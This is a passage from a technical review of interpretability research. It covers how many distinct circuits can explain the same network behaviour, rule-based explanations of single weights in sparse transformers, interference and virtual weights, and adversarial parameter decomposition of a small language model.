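| Hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 explanations | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| One network trained on up to 4 logic gates at once | Fewer explanations | Fewer explanations |
| Training continued to a very low loss | No clear change | Slightly fewer formulas fit |
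| Noise added to the training inputs | Circuits fall from 52.3 to 28.6 on average, but total readings rise from 107,000 to 285,000 | No clear change |
| Training inputs more evenly balanced | Fewer circuits, but more readings of each | No clear change |

In the experiment on width, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. The circuit-first counts there are lower bounds because the program skipped the densest circuits. Adding gates beyond four made no further significant difference. The decline up to four gates suggests that a network that has to compute more has less room for spare pathways, though even these networks usually had many explanations.

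Enumerating every circuit becomes impossible as networks grow, but it may still be possible for a small part of a larger network. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had five hidden layers, two of 128 neurons followed by three of 3 neurons. The small final part had 3,209 valid circuits. Adding the rest of the network, uncut, to any of these gives a circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits.

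### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

A pretrained language model has too many neurons to test every subset. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, instead chose 12 neurons for each question and tested all 4,096 subsets of them.

The questions require two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" with Scar, the model must first identify the main character, Simba. Yavuz recorded the neurons' activations while the model answered the easier question of who the main character is, then copied them into its run on the full question, but only at the last token of the prompt. A subset of neurons "flips" the answer if the model then scores Simba higher than Scar.

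| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Twelve randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each flip the answer.

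Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the original difference between the two answers' scores. At a margin of 4, the model gives the right answer about 55 times the probability of the other. Non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases below that margin and in 4 of the 13 at or above it. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and calls the comparison exploratory.

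Arithmetic may explain much of this pattern. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so suppose each of the 12 lowers the margin by 0.5. With a margin of 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. With a margin of 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must share at least six. Separate alternatives therefore disappear at high confidence, even though the neurons are still equally interchangeable.

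The missing alternatives might also lie outside the chosen 12. The experiment shows which neurons can change an answer when overwritten, but these may not be the neurons that normally produce it.

### Searching for a different circuit

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits across a whole model, the smaller version of GPT-2. Their main task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is Mary. They search for a small set of edges (connections between large components, such as attention heads or MLP layers) that does the task with all other edges set to zero. After finding one set, they search again with a penalty for reusing those edges.

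The search produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both 100% accurate, which shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either one. This is roughly double the overlap of about 46 edges expected from two random selections of these sizes, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. On eight other tasks, the overlap between two accurate circuits was between 5.1% and 11.0%.

Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times. They concluded that the circuits do not converge on a common core, but their figures suggest that there is a small one. Each run kept about 3% of the edges, so by chance practically no edge would appear in all 20 circuits. But 20 edges did, or 11 with the penalty. Those 11 edges were over 90% accurate on their own, and a set of three reached 86.7%. When the researchers prohibited those three edges, the search found no circuit above 80% for the whole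 task. It did succeed on each half separately, still without the three edges, when they divided the sentences by the order in which the two names first appear.

A circuit may also combine several mechanisms. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) showed this by mixing two tasks in one dataset. It scored circuits in Llama-3.1-8B on a scale where 1 means matching the full model and 0 means doing no better than an empty circuit. A circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit found on the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Of its edges, 15% were shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the circuit for the box task and 28% with both. The search returned one circuit because it averages over all the examples, and the high scores did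 not show that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues then compared circuits for different versions of the same task, such as sentences with two people and with three. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. These results show that "the circuit for a task" can depend on which examples the experimenter includes. Because the two versions use different inputs, the results don't show that one fixed set of inputs has several circuits.

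### From several circuits to an unknown mechanism

The argument against identifiability is that several circuits pass the same test on the same network but imply different explanations of how the network reaches its answer. Passing the test therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

The enumeration settles the first premise for small networks, and two accurate circuits settle it for GPT-2 under the test Chen and colleagues used. The second premise is harder to judge, because some of the accounts may be the same explanation in different words. In the second XOR network, one fitting formula is "not both, and at least one" and another is "not (both or neither)". They use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high activation counts as 1 or 0.

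Such repetition also inflates the count for the four-unit network. Three of its six masks only add the silent unit h3 to the other three, and the masks that keep only h1 or only h2 duplicate each other, so the six masks give two distinct accounts.

Some disagreements must be about facts rather than wording, such as whether the output depends on neuron Q, which is distinct from neuron P. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that, in larger models, circuits found through different but defensible analysis choices are not functionally interchangeable.

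The conclusion is about the test and does not imply that the network lacks a definite mechanism. Anyone with the model file can follow every multiplication, but it remains undetermined which smaller account of them should count as the explanation.

### Whether uniqueness is needed

One reply is that a network may really have several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, so a complete explanation should list them all. Chen and colleagues argue that this should be common in large models because each edge contributes to the score of the right answer, and there are so many possible sets of edges that some very different sets must have nearly the same total. If the right answer leads by more than the difference between two sets' totals, both sets give that answer.

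Removing edges from the intact GPT-2 gives direct evidence of redundancy. Removing any one of the three edges in the small core left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This doesn't show that every alternative circuit is a pathway the model uses. Choosing 1,158 of roughly 32,500 edges allows about 7,200 bits of choice, far more than the 291 bits that were enough for Drori's search to build a circuit for a nonsense task. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

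*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well, instead of one chosen arbitrarily. If several circuits fit a behaviour equally well, an outsider cannot assume that inspecting one covers the others, or that disabling one will stop the behaviour.

Another reply is that an explanation only needs to predict and control behaviour. Méloux and colleagues compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so a physicist can use either. However, circuits that agree on a test set may disagree on other inputs. In Drori's two-name task, many circuits that passed the test followed the second name, although the full model mostly follows the first.

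It is also possible to control a network's behaviour without understanding it well. In a separate experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero in Qwen3-0.6B while it answered questions about capital cities. This lowered the model's margin by 27%, and by 24% on new questions. Yet replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Zeroing these neurons reliably disrupts the answers, but there is no evidence that they hold information about a particular capital, such as Paris. Predicting and controlling a network's behaviour is not enough to show an outsider which parameters it relies on, since different circuits give different lists of parameters.

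### Stricter tests

Researchers can reduce the number of remaining explanations by permitting fewer candidates, for instance by preferring the smallest circuit, or by asking more questions about the network.

Méloux and colleagues found that they could not single out one explanation of their networks by size, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject another. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that a circuit cannot always be minimal while also matching the model's behaviour and including everything relevant.

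More tests can help if they target cases where the explanations disagree. To decide between "not P" and "Q and not P", an experimenter could force both neurons to their low values. The output should be 1 under the first explanation and 0 under the second. Adding tests can never increase the number of explanations that match every result exactly, but it may not reduce the number to one. For example, the 159 placements in the first XOR network had already passed a test that swaps activations between inputs.

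In GPT-2, circuits that had to match more of the model's output were more similar to each other, though still far from identical. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and rewarded only the right answer, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their combined edges. When they rewarded matching the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34%. These circuits were also larger, with an average of 499 edges instead of 320, perhaps because they had to preserve more than the task.

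A test must also rank circuits correctly, and whether it does depends on how it removes the parts outside each circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examined how often a standard faithfulness score ranks the worse of two circuits higher. In one group of automatically discovered circuits, this happened in 24.4% of comparisons when the removed parts took values from other inputs. When they took average values, it happened in 46.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

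Tests that are too strict defeat their purpose, because a description that had to match every activation under every possible intervention would be little simpler than the network itself. A unique explanation is therefore useful only if it is still short enough to read.

### Sparse and quantised networks

No study appears to have counted the alternative circuits in a weight-sparse or quantised network, or deliberately searched for them as Chen and colleagues did. The nearest measurement is by Sheng and Fu, who repeated their extraction on the same trained model and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections. The overlap was 0.78 to 0.80. But at 75% sparsity, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, so the measured overlap is weak evidence that the extraction found the same circuit each time. Even a perfectly repeatable search could keep returning the same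 circuit when many others would also pass.

Sparsity and quantisation alone don't guarantee that a behaviour has only one circuit. With h3 deleted from the four-unit network, every remaining non-zero weight is 1 or −1, but h1 and h2 each still reproduce the output on their own.

Sparse training might still reduce the number of alternative circuits. A limit on non-zero weights could discourage spare pathways, much as training on several gates seems to have done. But Gao and colleagues also make their sparse models wider, and in the small networks greater width was associated with far more explanations. A direct test would be to train the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues with most weights forced to zero, or with only a few permitted values, and count the explanations again.

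## Whether individual weights can be explained

A weight-sparse network may have few enough non-zero weights for researchers to explain them one at a time, without choosing a task or searching for a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried this on random samples of weights from four language models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026) that the goal was a short piece of code that correctly predicts when a given weight matters.

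### Testing a rule for one weight

The test has four steps:

1. A program runs the model on a body of text twice, once intact and once with the weight set to zero, and records the average loss each time.
2. It measures how much the predicted probabilities change at each token, and keeps the tokens that together account for 90% of the total change.
3. A language model reads these tokens in context and writes a rule, which is a short Python function that returns true or false for every token. By default, the program collects 100 candidate rules per weight.
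4. For each rule, the program runs the model with the weight restored only where the rule is true, then with the weight restored only where it is false.

Let L₁ be the intact model's loss and L₀ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L_true and L_false are the losses from the two runs in step 4. Then:

recovery = 1 − (L_true − L₁) / (L₀ − L₁)

inverse = 1 − (L_false − L₁) / (L₀ − L₁)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

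The program keeps the rule with the highest score. The weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75, inverse is at most 0.25, and the rule's coverage (the share of tokens where it is true) is at most 0.5.

Suppose the text has 1,000 tokens and the intact model's average loss is 2. Removing one weight raises the loss by 0.05 on 20 tokens and changes nothing elsewhere, so the average rises to 2.001. The rule "the token is *return*" is true for 30 tokens, including 18 of the 20. Restoring the weight at those 30 tokens leaves two tokens with a higher loss and an average of 2.0001, so recovery is 1 − 0.0001/0.001 = 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead leaves 18 tokens with a higher loss and an average of 2.0009, so inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.9, and the weight passes.

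| Tokens where the rule is true | Affected tokens among them | Coverage | Recovery | Inverse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 of 20 | 3% | 0.9 | 0.1 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 of 20 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.75 | Fails |
| 500, chosen at random | About 10 of 20 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Fails |
| 600 | 20 of 20 | 60% | 1 | 0 | Fails on coverage |

The coverage limit excludes rules that succeed by restoring the weight almost everywhere. A random rule recovers a share of the effect roughly equal to its coverage, so under the limit it should score about 0.5 at most.

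One weight in Gao and colleagues' model has the rule "the token is *import* or *from*", with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. Removing the weight changes the average loss by 0.00042 nats.

The formulas work equally well for a weight whose removal lowers the loss, because the top and bottom of each fraction both change sign. A successful rule therefore shows where a weight has its effect, but not whether the effect is useful.

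### Results in four models

With 100 candidate rules per weight, some may fit the original text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore scored the chosen rules again on ten separate samples of new text. A weight counted towards the robust rate, their strictest measure, only if its score on new text was high enough and confidently above the level expected of an uninterpretable weight.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a workshop abstract on the same study, reports higher figures from a single check on new text.

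| Model | Training text | Passed a single check | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | Python code | 35% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | Children's stories | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | Children's stories | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | General text | 5% | 0.4% |

The abstract of the full paper gives a third range for sparse models, 12 to 31%, which presumably comes from a less demanding count, since the robust rate is at most 15.0%. The robust rates are the safest figures because they depend least on which text the experimenters sampled. All these percentages refer to non-zero weights. If zeros were included, almost every weight in the sparsest models would count as explained.

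Repeating the check mattered most for the dense models. In the sparse models, about 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights remained after allowing for differences between text samples. Only 47% remained in Pythia, a dense model, so about half of the apparent variation in its weights' scores was noise.

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison between sparse and dense training because they share a basic design and a training text. Gao and colleagues' model and Pythia differ in many other ways. The absolute rates depend on which language model writes the rules. Rates from the four language models tested differed by up to about 30 percentage points at the 0.75 threshold, and stronger models found more rules that passed. However, the four networks ranked in the same order whichever language model was used.

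Rules work better for weights with larger effects. The sparse models have many such weights, and most of them have a rule that passes. The dense models have few, and their rules are less likely to hold on new text. Sparse training therefore seems to concentrate the effects in fewer weights and make the strong weights easier to describe. The 15% of weights with robust rules may account for much more than 15% of the total effect, because they tend to be the weights with larger effects.

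### What the test leaves out

A rule identifies the tokens where a weight matters but not what the weight computes there, a limit that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge. For example, someone who knows that a weight matters at "import" and "from" still doesn't know which next tokens it makes more likely.

Even so, rules for single weights can reveal structure that a label for a whole hidden unit hides. One unit in Gao and colleagues' model is active mainly on numbers. It has nine non-zero input weights, and their rules separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. In Drori's sparse model, a unit that seems to detect verbs of speech has 86 non-zero input weights. The experimenters examined the 20 with the strongest effects and sorted them by their rules:

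| Tokens in the rule | Weights |
|---|---|
| Verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered" | 6 |
| Verbs of thought, such as "believed" | 3 |
| "would" and "could" | 1 |
| Commas and full stops | 7 |
| Other specific tokens or patterns | 3 |

The weights for verbs of thought and verbs of speech push the unit in opposite directions, which may help distinguish the two. The groups are partly a matter of judgement, though. The rule for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27, so that weight fails the test.

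A weight may also fail because the rules are too simple to describe it. Most rules check a single token, and few depend on tokens more than two or three positions away. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes a closing quotation mark less likely while the string is still open. The best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When the rule could also use the eight preceding tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Such Python rules also can't easily express meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. For these reasons, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their rates as a lower bound on what such a method could find.

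Very small effects cause a different problem. Both formulas divide by L₀ − L₁, so the scores mean little when that difference is no larger than the measurement error. In the speech-verb unit, 66 of the 86 input weights had effects below the noise level. The test can't explain these weights, but it doesn't show that they are unused either.

The test also removes only one weight at a time, so it misses overdetermined effects. If either of two weights is enough to produce an effect, L₀ − L₁ is zero for each and the scores are undefined. Two weights whose effects cancel may each get a convincing rule.

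### Interference weights

Some weights affect the output without serving any purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains how this can happen when a network has more features than channels to carry them.

Suppose a network has to copy three numbers to three outputs, but has only two channels in between. It can give each number its own direction in a plane, with 120 degrees between any two. The effective weight from an input to an output is then the cosine of the angle between their directions:

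| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Input 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Input 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Copying the inputs needs only the weights of 1. The weights of −0.5 are interference weights, which arise because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. If only the first input is 1, a ReLU at each output turns the negative values into zero, so the answer is correct. If the first two inputs are both 1, their outputs are 0.5 instead of 1.

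When Olah and colleagues trained two small networks of this type from different seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated example, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

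In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for the same effect in a trained transformer. The model is dense, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Everything passes through 256 residual channels. To find the direct effect of one token on another token's score, they multiplied the first token's 256 embedding values by the second token's 256 output weights and added the products. They called the result a virtual weight because the model file doesn't store it as a single number.

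They also replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider substitute whose 4,096 features are meant to be easier to interpret, and added a correction for its errors. The links between tokens, positions, features and output scores total about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of stored parameters.

Turner and colleagues define a virtual weight's helpfulness as the average rise in training loss when they remove it. A helpful weight has a positive value and a harmful one has a negative value. Some virtual weights add directly to the score of a possible next token, j. If w is such a weight, s is the strength of its input and p is the probability the model gives to j, removing w changes the loss at one position by:

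log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if j is the actual next token, otherwise 0)

With w = 2, s = 1 and p = 0.1, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.09 when j is wrong and raises it by 1.91 when j is right. If those values were the same every time, the weight would help overall only if j were right more than about 4.5% of the time, or about 2.6% with w = 4. Whether a weight helps or hurts therefore depends on how often j occurs in that context, and a reader can't work it out from the size of w alone.

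A large weight may also have almost no effect. If p is one in a million, removing a weight of 4 when j is wrong lowers the loss by only about 0.000001, because j is very unlikely even with 4 added to its score.

### Why size is poor evidence of use

Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful virtual weights at every magnitude. For the token "IN", the largest virtual weight raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects it. Someone who read the weights in order of size would conclude that the model had learned to continue "IN" with "utions".

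Size is sometimes a good guide to which weights are helpful. In the same model, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text raise the scores of the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But a reader can't tell from size alone whether a large weight is helpful.

To measure how much a weight changes the predictions, for better or worse, Turner and colleagues use a quantity they call effectiveness. For a weight that adds directly to a token's score, it is:

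½ · w² · average of s²p(1 − p)

With s = 1, a weight of 2 on a token with a probability of 0.1 has an effectiveness of 0.18. A weight of 4 on a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000008, about 22,000 times smaller, although the weight is twice as large.

Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Removing the smallest weights raised the loss much more at almost every level of pruning. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, so effectiveness doesn't fully separate the two.

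In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, measured over a billion tokens, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. The other 40% or so were harmful on average, though many values were too close to zero for the sign to be certain. The helpful effects added up to about 13 times the harmful ones, so most of the harmful weights had only weak effects.

Large weights can also cancel one another. For a feature that is active on line breaks, the largest positive weights come from the token's position in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite direction, so the two effects add up to little more than a constant. Negative weights from other kinds of white space best explain when the feature is active.

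These results apply directly only to virtual weights in one small dense model. Removing a virtual weight doesn't correspond to changing any single stored weight, so the study doesn't show how many entries in a model's file are harmful or unused. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) studies stored weights in dense language models with a billion parameters or more. Yu and colleagues had earlier found a few "super weights" by tracing unusually large activations back to their source. When Subramanian and colleagues set these weights to zero in OLMo-1B, perplexity rose more than 3,600-fold and accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 61% to 27%, close to chance. Perplexity also rose by orders of magnitude in four other models.

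In another five models, zeroing weights chosen only for their large size had no measurable effect. A weight can therefore be among the largest in its model and still make little difference to average performance. The large weights may still be used on some inputs, and other weights in these five models may be critical.

Neither study tested weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues' top-k method ranks stored weights by size, but the network keeps training after each cut and can adapt to the remaining weights. Even in a finished sparse model, a weight's size partly reflects an arbitrary choice of scale, because the weights into and out of an attention head's values can be rescaled in the same way as those of a ReLU unit. An outsider has to remove a weight and measure the effect to find out whether it matters.

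Turner and colleagues doubt that a better ranking of virtual weights would produce a readable model. They estimate that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or roughly 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original file. They think describing the model in terms of different parts is more promising, since the same network can look dense or sparse depending on how it is divided.

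## Splitting dense weights into parts used on each input

Parameter decomposition tries to write the weights of a trained dense model as a sum of simple parts, so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. It leaves the original model unchanged. An outsider can apply it to a model that someone else trained, which isn't possible with sparse training. However, a second round of training produces the parts, so the outsider also has to check that they describe the original model.

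### From toy networks to a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the reasoning behind splitting weights into parts. If training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, it is natural to look for them there instead of in the activations.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed three requirements for the parts: they should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on each input, and each should be simple. The first requirement is stricter than matching the network's behaviour, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes on an input, keeps the k parts with the highest estimates, and trains them to reproduce the original network's output.

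This attribution-based method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but it would be hard to use on anything larger. Each part takes as much memory as the whole network, and the experimenter has to choose k without knowing how many parts the network needs. Gradients can also poorly predict what happens when a part is removed.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced all three features. Each part belongs to a single weight matrix. Small trained networks predict how much of each part can be removed, and the program tests those predictions by removing random amounts of the parts. They, too, tested their method only on toy networks.

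In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, which keeps the random removals and adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging removals. They applied it to every layer of a small language model.

### Parts, importance values and masks

Each part is a rank-one matrix defined by two lists of numbers, V and U. It multiplies each incoming activation by the matching entry of V, adds up the products, and multiplies U by the sum. For example, V = (3, 1) and U = (1, 2) give the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). If the activations are (2, 1), the sum is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 and the part outputs (7, 14).

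A part of a 768 × 768 weight matrix takes only 1,536 numbers to store but can contribute to all 589,824 weights. Each weight is normally the sum of contributions from many parts, so a list of the parts a model needs is different from a list of the parameters it uses.

The parts of a matrix W may not add up to it exactly, so the method defines a remainder:

Δ = W − (U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …)

The sum is exact by definition when it includes the remainder. The program always treats the remainder as removable, so the description is penalised if the remainder contains anything essential.

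Every part also has a causal importance value, g, at each token position. A value of 1 means that the model needs the whole part there, and 0 means that the part can be removed completely or partly. The program tests these values by multiplying each part by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1, so the mask can be anything from g to 1. If g is 1, the mask must be 1, and if g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. The model's predictions should stay almost the same for every choice of r, including choices that change many parts at once.

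A separate transformer predicts the importance values from the activations of the model under study. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as that model has. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as training the model. Measured roughly as parameters times tokens, the computation used to train the transformer alone was about twice that used to train the model.

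Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all parts and positions | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Parts that are important at many positions | 0.0001 |
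| Remainder size | The average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the third loss closer to a count of the parts with importance above zero.

The fourth loss, the frequency loss, discourages one part from doing two unrelated jobs. Suppose a part is important at eight positions in a batch, four for each job. Splitting it into two parts, one for each job, still leaves one important part at each position, so the count of important parts does not change. The frequency loss does change. Up to a constant factor, its penalty for a part that is important at s positions is s·log₂(1 + s). The penalty is 8·log₂ 9, or about 25.4, for the single part and 2 × 4·log₂ 5, or about 18.6, for the two parts together.

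### Why unneeded parts must be removable in every combination

A simpler test would remove all the unneeded parts together and compare the output with the original network's. Bushnaq and colleagues show how a meaningless decomposition can pass this test. For each training input, one could construct a part that gives the right output for that input, and mark it as important only there. One more part, never marked as important, would make all the parts sum to the original weights. Such a decomposition is a lookup table of the training data and contains no information about how the network works, much like a mask that selects a circuit for a nonsense task.

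The stricter rule excludes the lookup table, because the parts invented for other inputs would disrupt the output if left in. It also makes the test monotonic, meaning that a sufficient set should stay sufficient when parts are added. If one set is sufficient on one text and another set on a second text, the two sets together should be sufficient on both.

With each unit of the four-unit network as a part, the rule counts h1, h2 and h4 as needed at x = 0.5, although h2 and h4 cancel. If only h1 had an importance of 1, the masks of h2 and h4 would affect the output:

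y = x(1 + m₂ − m₄)

The output stays at x only when the two masks are equal, and the rule also permits unequal ones.

This example also shows why random masks may not be enough. If m₂ and m₄ are random, the average squared error at x = 0.5 is about 0.04, but the worst case is 0.25. With thousands of parts, random masks are very unlikely to come close to the worst case.

The conclusion about h1, h2 and h4 depends on treating each unit as a part, whereas the method learns its parts. The output weights of the four units are (1, 1, 5, −1), and for x between 0 and 1 their activations are (x, x, 0, x). The output weights can be split in several ways:

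| Needed part | Removable part | Output of the needed part | Output of the removable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 5, −1) | x | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 5, −1) | x | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 5, 0) | x | 0 |

In every row, the removable part outputs zero whatever its mask, so all three splits pass every test on these inputs. They have the same number of needed parts and the same five losses. Only the last split includes h4's weight in the needed part. So the rule gives one answer for a given split, but it may not determine which split to use.

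Overdetermination leaves another ambiguity. If either of two parts is enough for a task, either can be marked as needed and the other as removable. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) found this problem in a toy transformer with deliberate redundancy. The decomposition missed many attention parts, and the remainder contained equivalents of parts it had found. Preliminary evidence suggested the same omission in a decomposition limited to CSS code, but a similar decomposition for two Python libraries seemed to capture everything relevant.

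### Results on a model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer transformer trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. These matrices hold about 28 million parameters. The researchers did not decompose the table that converts tokens to and from activations, which holds more than half of the model's parameters.

The program started with 38,912 parts, and 9,972 were still live at the end, meaning their average importance was above one in a million.

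| Layer | Live parts | Average number used per position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

On average, the model uses 205 parts at each position, about 2% of the live ones. Each part has 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so together they contain between about 310,000 and 790,000. That is too many to read, so a reader has to rely on descriptions of the parts. Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit can be read directly because it has only nine edges.

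Many of the parts have recognisable roles. One attention part is active on the word "it", and another on line breaks. To test this more widely, the experimenters showed a language model several inputs on which a part was active, plus one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. After they discarded importance values below 0.1, the parts scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders. Most attention parts spread across several heads, so an analysis that treated each head as a unit would split them up.

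The method didn't split the weights more finely when it started with more parts. As the experimenters varied the starting number from half to four times the original, the number of parts active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used almost all the features they were given.

A good decomposition should also preserve the model's predictions when unneeded parts are removed. The next table gives the validation loss without the remainder, and its last column shows how much of the original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

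| Parts kept | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random permitted masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts add up to almost the whole model, but keeping only those judged necessary for each input gives a model about as good as the original was after 12% of its training. Random masks do better because they keep some of each part judged unnecessary, so those parts must together still contribute something.

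Transcoders trained on the final output can beat these losses when tested under the same conditions as in training. Replacing all the MLP layers then raised the loss by as little as 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the adversarial decomposition. Under different test conditions, those transcoders raised the loss by up to 3.5, while the decomposition's figures stayed in the same range. The decomposition's parts are pieces of the original weights, so they have less opportunity to learn to correct one another's errors.

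### How much robustness to demand

The result is worse under the adversary, which uses gradients to adjust r. The experimenters used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the masked model's predictions moved from the original model's.

| Adversarial steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than uniform guessing, even though the adversary can remove a part only as far as its importance value permits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that the decomposition only partly meets the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination.

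Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue against aiming for complete robustness. Networks may contain more circuits than neurons, and the circuits that are idle on an input still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 idle parts each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down, so that together they cancel. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.09, but an adversary that removes only the parts that push it down shifts it by 5. Preventing such shifts would require marking all 1,000 parts as needed, and the description would no longer be short.

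The experimenters make the adversary use the same r for a given part in every text of a batch, so that it looks for systematic faults instead of noise in one text. The divergences in the table come from batches of 128 texts under this restriction, so the breakdown at 160 steps did not come from tuning the masks separately to each text. But with almost 39,000 parts to adjust, the adversary may still have exploited noise in those 128 texts. Testing the same masks on new texts would help to settle this.

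They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might realistically make, such as deleting the parts a model uses for biology. This is a sensible standard for editing a model. In one test, they changed a single part, which made the model more likely to put an "o" in its emoticons, though they chose this example because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons. An outsider checking whether a part is unused on a given text needs a stronger assurance than an importance of zero provides.

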